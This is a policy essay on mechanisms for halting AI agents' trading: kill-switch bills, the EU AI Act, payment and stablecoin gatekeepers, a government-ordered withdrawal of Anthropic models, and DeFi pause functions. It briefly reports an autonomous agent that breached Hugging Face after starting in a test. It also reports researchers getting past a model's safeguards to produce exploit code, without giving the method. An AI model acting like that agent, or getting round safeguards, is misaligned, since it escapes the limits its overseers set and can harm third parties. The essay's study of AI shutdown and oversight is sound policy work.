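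The Secretary could order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or "use pattern". The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

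These provisions supply much of the accountability that a private halt lacks. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one. By contrast, the SEC's suspension of a single stock lasts at most ten business days, and a Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes.

The bill is aimed at companies that supply AI, so it would not cover an ordinary marketplace that only matches other people's agents. A company is covered only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one. It must also offer that technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A very large retailer that sold access to its own shopping agents might be covered, but the Secretary's order would then apply only to the retailer's AI, and other agents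 could keep trading on its site. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, so later rules could cover more companies.

The definition of an incident is another obstacle. The energy price cycle that Reid and colleagues imagine can occur when every agent works as intended, so it would not count as unintended conduct or a loss of control, however much it cost consumers.

The power to suspend a use pattern comes closest to a trading halt. After a covered incident, the Secretary could describe the pattern as "selling cloud-computer hours" and order a developer to refuse that work. Every agent running on the developer's servers would have to stop selling hours, on any venue and in any country, while the model's other users could continue. But agents on other models could keep trading, and the developer would need a reliable way to recognise the pattern.

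Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the bill's new power would have applied to the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test, and the bill excludes structured testing.

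### The Senate bill and the prospects for both

According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Republican Senator John Kennedy's proposed AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. The bill would therefore give no official the power to halt anything, and it would not cover marketplaces. It offers the case for a public authority little beyond a guarantee that a switch exists.

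On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement could cover AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Paul's objection blocked the fast procedure but did not defeat the bill.

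The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, someone will have to introduce it again. Lieu will be better placed to do that, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November and will hold the majority in January.

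Democrats will also control the Senate, but President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues, lists Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so an override would need dozens of Republican votes.

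Other proposals also target AI developers. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Passing any of these proposals would still leave nobody with the authority to halt an agent marketplace as such.

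### Existing powers to stop AI systems

Some countries already have laws on stopping AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez surveys forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and three of those deal with systems that are already running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and an older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization.

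The other four deal with a service or how people use it. California's AI Transparency Act requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer changes the system so it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Under two Chinese measures, regulators can order a company to suspend a service, mainly to control content. A second Korean law lets a minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

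Three articles of the EU AI Act divide the power to stop AI among different parties:

- **Article 14(4)(e)** requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, so that the system halts in a safe state.
- **Article 26(5)** requires the organisation using such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
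- **Article 93(1)(c)** lets the European Commission require the maker of a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind most chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Perez points out that no public authority can press the stop button required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Commission can decide whether a company may keep a model on the market, but that decision applies to everything people do with the model. Neither power suits a trading halt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary buying and selling, so most shopping agents would not need a stop button.

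Korea's older law gives officials a more direct power. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Officials can use this power only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, which would rule out most price crashes. Perez also doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated institution to support it.

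Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete of the three. After a serious incident, developers and providers must quickly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a temporary suspension. This combination of private duty and public power resembles the roles of US exchanges and the SEC. But the Vietnamese power applies to individual AI systems, so if thousands of agents on different systems were all selling, officials would have to identify and suspend each system separately.

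None of the forty instruments fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. US law offers the least for dealing with a system that is already running. The US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, but it did so through an export-control order.

Perez's survey leaves out laws that govern older activities in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Securities law is one such law, so the SEC's power to suspend trading does not appear among the forty. The survey is good evidence that AI law lacks a trading halt, but the omission favours the public-authority view, because an official may still have the power to halt trading under a law about trade.

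### Perez's proposed emergency authority

Perez argues that the term "kill switch" is misleading because it makes stopping sound like a matter of engineering. He breaks the problem into four questions: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last two matter a great deal in a market because the staff who see the selling may not know its cause, as in the cloud-computer example.

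His reform has two layers. The first aims to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. It would create a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agentic system at each point where someone could do so. It would also give a public authority emergency power to order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, meaning the services an AI system depends on, such as computing. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence that a stop must be based on. The second layer prepares for a stop that fails, with backups and fallback arrangements that don't rely on AI.

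The infrastructure power would change agent trade the most, because an agent can move to another marketplace but can't run without computing. An order to a computing provider would reach its customers' agents in any marketplace, whatever they were buying. The drawback is that the same provider may run a hospital's records system, so an order would have to specify exactly which activity to stop.

An emergency halt on trade would also be technically easier than a kill switch for AI. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. A trading halt can leave every agent running as long as the venues refuse their orders. This is a reason to direct the authority's first orders at venues and keep its power over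 infrastructure in reserve.

It remains uncertain whether the main gap is in law or technology. In Perez's data on past AI incidents, legal authority was usually missing when the harm was economic, but technology was usually missing when the system was agentic.

### Most agent trade is in ordinary goods and services

Critics can object that the regulators with experience of halts have no power over most of what agents buy. The SEC can suspend trading in securities, and the European halts cover financial instruments. Cloud-computer hours, data, software and groceries are neither. If traders dealt in futures on cloud-computer hours, the CFTC could order the futures exchange to act in an emergency, but trading in the hours themselves would continue.

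One reply is that legislators can attach a halt power to something other than a financial instrument. Governments already stop dangerous activities outside finance, as the US did when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. *The Law of Stop* traces requirements for stopping equipment to an 1893 law that made US railways fit continuous brakes to trains. The House bill applies to the AI system, whatever the system is buying. But a law that covered every purchase by an agent would make one authority responsible for groceries, insurance and software, and no existing agency understands all of those markets. Senator Paul's question about prescriptions would apply even more strongly to such a law.

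A second reply is that most trades end in a payment, and financial authorities already supervise payment firms, whatever the customer is buying. Breeden noted that the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to AI agents. The adapted rules could let an authority order payment firms to refuse agents' purchases of a particular item. This would still need careful legislation, because payment supervisors normally make sure that payments work and don't decide which purchases to allow.

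The case for a public authority is strongest when limited to a few goods, because it rests on harm to outsiders and many agent purchases cause little. If a thousand agents overpay for shoes, their owners bear the loss and can often return the shoes. But a collapse in the trade of electricity or computing time can cut off people who never used an agent. Legislators could list the goods that carry this risk and, for each one, give the power to halt trading to a regulator that already knows that market. Electricity usually has such a regulator, but cloud computing generally doesn't, so someone would have to take on the job.

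Even this narrower version is hard to justify by the market's current size, since Ling and colleagues found so little independent trade in the best-measured agent payment system. The case for acting now is that preparation is slow. Even US stock exchanges, which already had a common regulator, took years to write shared halt provisions into their rulebooks.

### The four venues under a public halt

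Suppose the US and the EU each pass a law listing cloud-computer hours as an essential good. Under both laws, if the price falls 10% within five minutes, trade in hours stops everywhere for 15 minutes. When the faulty feed sets off the selling, the price passes $1.80 on its way down to $1.40, and trading stops.

| Venue | Who has to obey | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | The US company | Trade stops |
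| B (30%) | The European company | Trade stops at the same time, if both laws rely on the same price data |
| C (20%) | Nobody, unless the program includes a way to pause it | Trade continues |
| D (10%) | The two parties to each deal | Law-abiding parties stop, but the authorities can't see the others |

This is a large improvement on the original example. A no longer has to guess what caused the selling, B has a rule to cite to its customers, and 70% of the market stops without a phone call. The two authorities would have to build the shared price data first, as the SEC did when it ordered stock exchanges to send in their prices. They could read C's trades from the public ledger, but would know about D's only if the law required the parties to report them.

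On its own, the House bill would do much less. The selling might not count as a covered incident, because most of the agents are doing what their owners set them up to do. If officials relied on the damage test instead, sellers losing 60 cents an hour would have to sell about 167 million hours before their losses reached $100 million. Even then, a court might not count those losses, since the buyers gained the same amount.

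If an incident did qualify, officials could order the model's developer to suspend the sale of hours. That order would reach agents on C and D, which the trading halt doesn't cover. But it would miss agents running other models that began selling when the price fell, and those agents would keep the crash going.

A public authority would also help with reopening, which was hard for A alone while hours were selling for less on C. The authority could make A and B reopen in a single auction that takes C's latest price into account. If cloud-computer hours were really worth about $2, buyers in the auction would have 15 minutes to learn that the feed was wrong and bid the price back up. They would also have a reason to buy on C, which would raise the price there without anyone having to intervene.

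## The case for halting through payment, identity, model and cloud providers

In the cloud-computer example, a public halt stopped trade on platforms A and B but missed the smart-contract market and the direct deals, where no company receives the halt order. The agents that trade there still rely on outside companies for a way to pay. Most also need an AI model on someone else's servers and a rented computer to run on, and some need a credential showing whom they act for. A company that supplies one of these services is a gatekeeper, because it can stop an agent from trading by withholding the service.

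Payment, identity, model and cloud providers are far fewer than the venues where agents could trade. A halt at a card network or model provider would cover even a new venue from the start if its agents paid with the same cards or ran on the same models. Relying on a few common models makes agents fail together, but it also makes it easier to stop them all at once.

A gatekeeper can stop a larger share of trades than its market share, because every trade needs two parties. Suppose a fraction *m* of agents depends on one model provider and agents trade with each other at random. If the provider cuts them off, a trade can go ahead only when both parties use something else, and the probability of that is (1 − *m*)². If *m* is 40%, the cut-off stops 64% of trades. If half of the affected agents immediately switch to another model, it stops 36%.

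### The Bank Underground proposal

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, made this case in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views. His post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, starts from the problem that an agent running in the cloud, across several companies and countries, often has no physical off switch.

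Governments have tried to control AI at the training stage by monitoring advanced chips. Denton argues that payments can be controlled for the same reasons as chips. Authorities can detect and count them and bar someone from making them, and a few firms handle most of them. Laws on money laundering and sanctions already rely on this concentration by requiring banks and card networks to watch for and block illegal payments. Withdrawing an agent's access to systems such as Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the network that carries messages between banks) could therefore work as a "kill switch", even if some payments got through, as long as it made trading on any real scale difficult.

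Denton lists five possible rules:

- Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage agents' software connections more tightly.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on what they can buy, or on how much.
- Firms would flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them.
- Authorities would have a power, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

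The last rule is the closest to a trading halt, but it depends on the first, because a payment firm can't pause agents' purchases unless it can tell them from people's. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency controls that affect financial stability, while consumer regulators handle registration. Alternatively, a new authority for AI agents could do both. He expects a mistaken rule to be simple to scale back, because firms can restore access as easily as they withdraw it.

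Agents could avoid this by paying from cryptocurrency wallets. Denton replies that most of what is worth buying still costs ordinary money, so agents or their owners must eventually convert their cryptocurrency at an exchange that regulators can reach. Relying on exchanges works better for sanctions than for a halt, because a sanctions authority can wait months for its target to cash out, while a 15-minute halt has to stop agents that earn and spend stablecoins all day without converting any.

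His other reply is that decentralized networks tend to concentrate around a few companies anyway, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Coinbase's dominance among x402 facilitators supports this claim, but a seller that Coinbase refused could use another facilitator.

### Card networks and banks

A company must register its agent to join Visa's programme for agents. Visa then issues a payment token, which is specific to that agent and substitutes for the customer's card number. The agent must request a payment credential before it can buy, and Visa checks the agent's signature when it makes the request. If Visa refused these requests, registered agents could not make new purchases.

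Suspending a payment token does much less damage than blocking a card. The card issuer StraitsX explains in *Token Lifecycle* that the card keeps working while a token is suspended, and that the token can be reactivated at any time. A customer whose shopping agent stopped during a halt could still use the card to buy things themselves.

A suspension can also take effect quickly. When a customer withdraws an agent's permission on Mastercard's network, the agent's next payment fails, according to the payments company Eco. The service that Mastercard (2026) launched in June for payments between agents gives every agent a credential and settles payments by card, bank account or stablecoin, so a halt there could cover several payment methods. But Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, so a halt would probably not undo purchases the network had already approved.

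Both networks can do this only to agents they recognise. An agent that types in its owner's card number looks much like the owner. Banks may also struggle to tell an agent from the account holder at login, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. But a banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot such agents, Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports. The brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That count doesn't show what share of agents Schwab catches, because it leaves out the ones Schwab failed to notice.

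When one bank blocks AI agents, their payments mostly move elsewhere. By November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that used its customers' card numbers, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents could still use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment company Stripe was also getting agents' purchases through on one-time virtual cards, although merchants complained that these cost more to accept. A halt would therefore have to come from the card networks, which sit above the banks.

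### Stablecoin issuers

Circle issues the stablecoin USDC, and Tether issues USDT. Each company can freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a blocklist in the token's smart contract. On Ethereum, each company can also pause all transfers of its token.

Both have frozen addresses many times:

- **August 2021:** A thief took about $600 million in various tokens from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Tether froze about $33 million of it the same day, but the thief still controlled most of the rest.
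- **August 2022:** The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where deposits came from. Circle froze about $75,000 at the listed addresses.
- **November 2023:** Tether froze about $225 million that it linked to a human-trafficking ring in Southeast Asia, after an investigation that took months.
- **May 2025:** Circle froze about $57 million connected with a failed cryptocurrency called LIBRA, under a US court's order. The judge lifted the freeze in August.

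The Tornado Cash case is the most relevant to a trading halt because the sanctions covered smart contracts that many people used, as well as individual wallets. If Circle blocked the address where venue C holds its USDC, trade in USDC on C would stop even though C has no operator. Depositors would also be unable to withdraw their USDC, whether or not they had done anything wrong. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning contracts that nobody could change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

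An issuer can freeze funds quickly once it decides to, but most of these decisions followed an investigation or a legal order. Tether's freezes also took two publicly visible steps, and some holders moved their money between them, the compliance company AMLBot reported in May 2025. An agent watching the ledger could do the same within seconds.

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It will require issuers to be technically able to seize, freeze, destroy or block tokens, and to comply with lawful orders to do so. US platforms may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and will do the same.

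A lawful order has to specify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and courts or agencies must be able to review it. An order listing C's addresses might meet this standard, but one covering "every wallet that trades cloud-computer hours" probably would not. The law also does not add new grounds for issuing an order, so an agency would need authority from another law to freeze tokens because a market was crashing.

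Issuers can see every transfer on the public ledger, which gives them a better view of C than any card network has of A or B. But the ledger doesn't record whether a person or an agent controls an address, and it often doesn't show what the payment was for.

### Identity registries

An identity registry records which agents are genuine and who operates them. Visa's agent programme already requires registration for payment. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore payment company Ant International announced a shared framework called Know-Your-Agent. The framework would trace every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, and monitor agents continuously so that they keep their certification, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

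In principle, one revocation could stop an agent at every seller that checks the registry. But according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*, each network keeps its own approval process, so Visa might not have to honor a refusal by Ant. When Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* covered the announcement, the companies had not published a timetable or technical specification, or said who would be liable for mistaken purchases.

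The monitoring is also designed to catch individual agents that misbehave. In Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, Mastercard executive Matthew Driver says the company tracks 18 or 19 variables, including whether an agent's model drifts and whether the agent causes more disputes than others. Agents that break the rules may face review and penalties. This monitoring would miss a crash among agents that each work as intended. A registry's operator doesn't see prices either, so they would need someone else to report the crash.

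### Model providers and cloud hosts

A model provider can cut off an agent wherever it trades and however it pays. The provider may also be the first to know why agents are selling. If thousands of customers' agents suddenly ask the model what to do about the same $0.20 price, the provider receives all those requests, while each venue sees only its own orders. However, the provider doesn't see the venues' prices and may not learn whether a sale went through.

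Cloud hosts can shut down the computers that agents run on, but they usually know little about what a customer's software is doing beyond how much computing it uses. Some also sell access to models. Customers can use Anthropic's models, for example, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so an order to withdraw a model has to cover those channels too.

The US government's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best evidence of how fast a provider can cut off a widely used model and how that affects the people who rely on it.

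### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

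The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the US, but it didn't require a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds. It advised companies to search their internal tools and customer systems for anything that called the two models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers found automated work frozen mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

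On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

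Anthropic disputed the reason for the order throughout. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and less capable models, and all of them could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

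Anthropic took less than five hours to remove the models after it received the letter, and almost 19 days passed before Fable 5 came back. Five hours is too long to wait in a market crash, but much of the day was spent arguing over whether to comply, and a trigger agreed in advance would avoid that argument. Shortening the time to reopen would be harder, because there was no agreed test for when the models were safe to restore. *The Law of Stop* nevertheless praises the staged return because it depended on evidence.

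The people who lost access had done nothing wrong. In a market, an interruption like this could also leave trades half finished. Suppose an agent has promised to deliver 100 hours of cloud computing to a buyer on marketplace A and plans to buy them on marketplace C. If the agent loses access to its model between the two trades, its owner still owes the hours and may not know that the agent has stopped.

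### Private companies would decide who can trade

Critics can object that gatekeepers would gain power over markets without a regulator's duties. A bank that refuses agents doesn't have to publish its reasons, and it may benefit from the refusal. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts because of the risk to customers and the company. *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that bank shares had come under pressure in September over fears that Meta's agent, Muse, would help people move money out of low-interest accounts. The block protects customers from faulty agents, but it also protects the bank's cheap deposits, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

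One argument for this approach is that payment, identity, model and cloud providers can already halt trading, so the choice is whether to put rules on that power. The law could also separate the decision to halt from its execution, as the GENIUS Act does. An authority would issue an order that courts can review, and the company would carry it out. Companies would have less discretion than they do today, because they would need a legal trigger for any halt that affects a whole market.

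The June episode gives reason to doubt that reply. A public official did give the order, but the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, according to *The Law of Stop*. The company complied anyway. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk defying the White House. Governments may find gatekeepers attractive because sending a letter to one company takes less effort than passing a law that binds a whole market.

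Even so, some of the order's critics defend the power itself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridicules the government's evidence but says the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline when it has a good reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also supports a power to block unsafe deployments, as long as it comes through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both positions would still let gatekeepers stop AI, but under rules that did not exist in June.

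### A supplier's customers are not a market

A more technical objection is that a gatekeeper's customers are rarely the same people who trade in one market, so cutting them off also stops unrelated work. The June order had this problem because the government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but the company could only exclude everyone.

Halting trade through a provider also affects buyers and sellers unequally. If a card network refuses payments, buyers can't buy, but sellers can keep posting lower offers. The quoted price may keep falling during the halt and be further from the real value when payments resume. A model provider could cause the same problem if the agents it cut off were mostly buyers. An exchange avoids this by holding both sides' orders and reopening with an auction.

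Some gatekeepers could halt trading more selectively than the objection assumes. Visa's agent programme uses purchase instructions that the customer has approved, so Visa may be able to tell what a registered agent is supposed to buy. That could make it easier to stop one kind of purchase by agents than by ordinary cardholders. For model providers, the classifier Anthropic built in June is an encouraging example. It blocks one kind of request and sends it to a less capable model, while everything else continues. A similar classifier could block requests to sell cloud-computer hours.

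But Anthropic spent part of those 19 days training its classifier, which still blocks some innocent work. Providers would therefore have to build and test a separate filter for each important market before any crash. Cloud hosts are the least able to do this, since most of them can't see what an agent is trading.

Gatekeepers also can't run a reopening. They can restore service immediately, but they don't know what price trading should restart at. The approach therefore works best for enforcing a halt that someone else has called, and a venue or authority is still needed to gather orders and find a price.

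### Three calls in the four-venue example

Suppose an authority has arranged a halt with the gatekeepers in advance. When the price of an hour drops below $1.80, the authority sends the same message to the main card network, the issuer of C's stablecoin and the developer of the model that many sellers share.

| Gatekeeper | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | Purchases by registered agents on A and B (70% of trading) | Sellers' offers, and agents that pay the way a person would |
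| Stablecoin issuer | Payments into and out of C (20%) | Any trade on C in a different stablecoin |
| Model developer | The first wave of sellers, on all four venues | Agents on other models, and copies of the model that people run themselves |

The first two gatekeepers could reach up to 90% of the market, compared with 70% under the public halt on venues, and neither needs a venue's consent. The model developer is the only one of the three sure to affect D, because the parties to a direct deal can pay each other by bank transfer or invoice. When the developer cuts off access, it also removes the sellers that started the crash, which should help the price.

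Cloud hosts have unusual power in this market because they supply the computer time being sold. A resold hour is worthless unless the host gives the buyer access to the computer. If the hosts stopped transferring hours between customers for 15 minutes, no one could deliver an hour on any venue, including D, during that time. Sellers of groceries or data don't depend on a single type of company in this way.

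Reopening in the wrong order would cause new losses. Suppose C sets its price from a pool of two assets, like the tokenised-share venues. That price can't change during a freeze, so if C froze at $1.40 and A reopened at $2, the first agent to reach C once it reopened would buy hours at the old price and resell them on A. The agent's profit would come at the expense of the people who supplied C's assets. To prevent this, the issuer could unfreeze C just before A and B hold a joint auction, so that buyers can raise C's price while the auction is collecting orders. The card network would have to restore payments by the time the auction ends so that the winning buyers can pay.

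## The case for halts written into protocols and run by emergency councils

A stablecoin freeze on venue C, the smart-contract market in the cloud-computer example, would trap depositors' money without stopping trade in other coins. A halt written into C's own program could stop trades in every currency and leave withdrawals open.

A smart-contract market may have no operator, but everyone who trades there has to use the same contract. If its code rejects every trade after a 10% fall in price, even an agent with no licence, known owner or fixed country has to stop. Enforcement doesn't depend on threatening to revoke licences, as it does with brokers, because forbidden trades fail. The rule is public, so an agent's owner accepts it by choosing to trade there, and it works the same way in every country.

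Decentralised finance (DeFi), the lending and trading services that run on smart contracts, has used such halts for years, mostly in response to theft. Halting trading in a crash is harder to justify than stopping a thief, because the sellers own what they are selling.

### The pause function

A smart contract stores its records, such as who has deposited what, on the blockchain. To make the contract pausable, its developer adds a switch to those records and puts a check at the start of each trading function. When the switch is on, the check rejects the transaction. Only addresses on a list can call the function that flips the switch.

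The developer can leave the pause check out of some functions. Users of a paused pool on Balancer, a smart-contract exchange, can't trade but can still withdraw their funds, according to *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to the voters who govern Balancer. Pausing and unpausing are also separate permissions, so different people can hold them.

The ability to halt trading has to be built into a protocol before an emergency. According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the options during an attack depend on whether developers made the system pausable or upgradeable, or gave up control of it entirely.

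An emergency council also needs someone available to act at any hour. When Balancer launched its second version, only a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign, could pause it. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* explains that there were doubts about whether the signers could coordinate in time, so a few people in different time zones shared control of a single address that could also pause the system. That address had no control over users' funds, and its power lasted only three months.

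### Automatic outflow limits

ERC-7265, a standard that developers proposed for Ethereum in 2023, lets a protocol restrict large outflows of tokens before anyone notices a problem. Tokens leaving the protocol pass through a separate circuit-breaker contract, which tracks how much has left recently. If the total is below a set limit, the contract sends the tokens to the recipient. If the total is above the limit, either the transaction fails or the contract holds the tokens for a cooling-off period, depending on which option the protocol's developers chose.

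Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol, one of the proposers, argued that teams usually react too late because an attacker can empty a protocol in seconds, according to The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*. With a limit, he said, most of the funds would be recoverable. The standard is meant for protocols whose code can still be upgraded, so it would not help older markets that nobody can change.

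An outflow limit is designed to catch large withdrawals, so it isn't quite a trading halt. But in August 2023 contributors suggested letting the breaker track any measure a protocol chooses, including sudden price changes. An agent marketplace could use that version to stop trading after a 10% fall in price.

The security auditor Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* describes a serious weakness in one circuit-breaker contract. Anyone with enough capital can trip the breaker by moving large sums, which traps everyone else's funds. When an administrator lifts the limit, the person who caused the halt can withdraw at the same time as the victims. The sudden rush can also distort prices. Stock exchanges avoid this with a reopening auction, but a breaker that releases all the tokens at once has no equivalent.

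### Emergency councils

An emergency council is a small group with limited power to pause a protocol. When a member or a security company watching the blockchain notices a problem, a member drafts a transaction to pause the protocol, and the others check and sign it. Once enough have signed, someone submits it, and trading stops when the blockchain records it.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes the emergency council at Aave, a lending protocol. Its members, called guardians, can pause particular markets or the whole protocol for a limited time, independently of the votes that govern Aave. The council at Curve, a smart-contract exchange, has narrower powers. It can stop the issue of reward tokens and pause a reserve that supports a stablecoin's price, but it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

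The lending protocol Liqwid prepared for an error much like the misplaced decimal point in the cloud-computer example. A March 2024 proposal gave its core team a "kill switch" for when a price feed fails. It needs only one signature and is meant to stop the market within 5 to 15 minutes. A council of guardians can also order a pause if four of them sign. Liqwid paused a market during a flash crash in October 2025, one of the few cases where the danger was a falling price rather than theft.

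### Balancer's expired pause windows

On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer's second version and took more than $100 million across nine blockchains. The error was in pools for assets of similar value. The pause function still worked in some of these pools and had expired in others, so comparing them shows fairly directly how useful a pause is.

The power to pause Balancer's older v5 pools had lasted only six months, while the power to pause its newer v6 pools lasts until February 2028. Hypernative, a security company that monitors blockchains, had automated controls on every affected network. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, these controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every v6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. AMBCrypto reports that this protected $19.3 million. Nobody could stop the v5 pools, and BlockSec found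 that this made the losses worse and allowed copycat attacks.

CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts Balancer's own losses at about $113 million, but a working pause on the v5 pools would not have saved all of it. Blockchain trackers had already counted $98 million in stolen funds soon after the first alert, so a pause that takes 20 minutes is more useful against a second attacker than against the first.

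Balancer deliberately made the power to pause expire. Its *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that anyone should be able to use the exchange without handing over control of their funds, and that a permanent power to pause it would undermine this principle. After a theft in 2023, *Payload PR* argued that a power to pause all the affected pools would have prevented every loss, and proposed the four-year window. The new rule could not apply to existing pools, and people left their money in them.

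### Radiant Capital's pause

Radiant Capital ran lending markets on several blockchains. In October 2024, hackers infected its developers' devices with malware that displayed a normal transaction while the developers signed a malicious one. The malicious transaction needed approval from three of 11 signers, according to Halborn, and gave the hackers control over Radiant's code.

Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* uses blockchain records to trace what followed. The hackers emptied Radiant's markets on the Arbitrum blockchain at 17:09:18 UTC. Radiant's automated system paused lending on Ethereum 17 seconds later and on BNB Chain five seconds after that. Even so, the hackers took $18 million on BNB Chain 80 seconds after the pause there.

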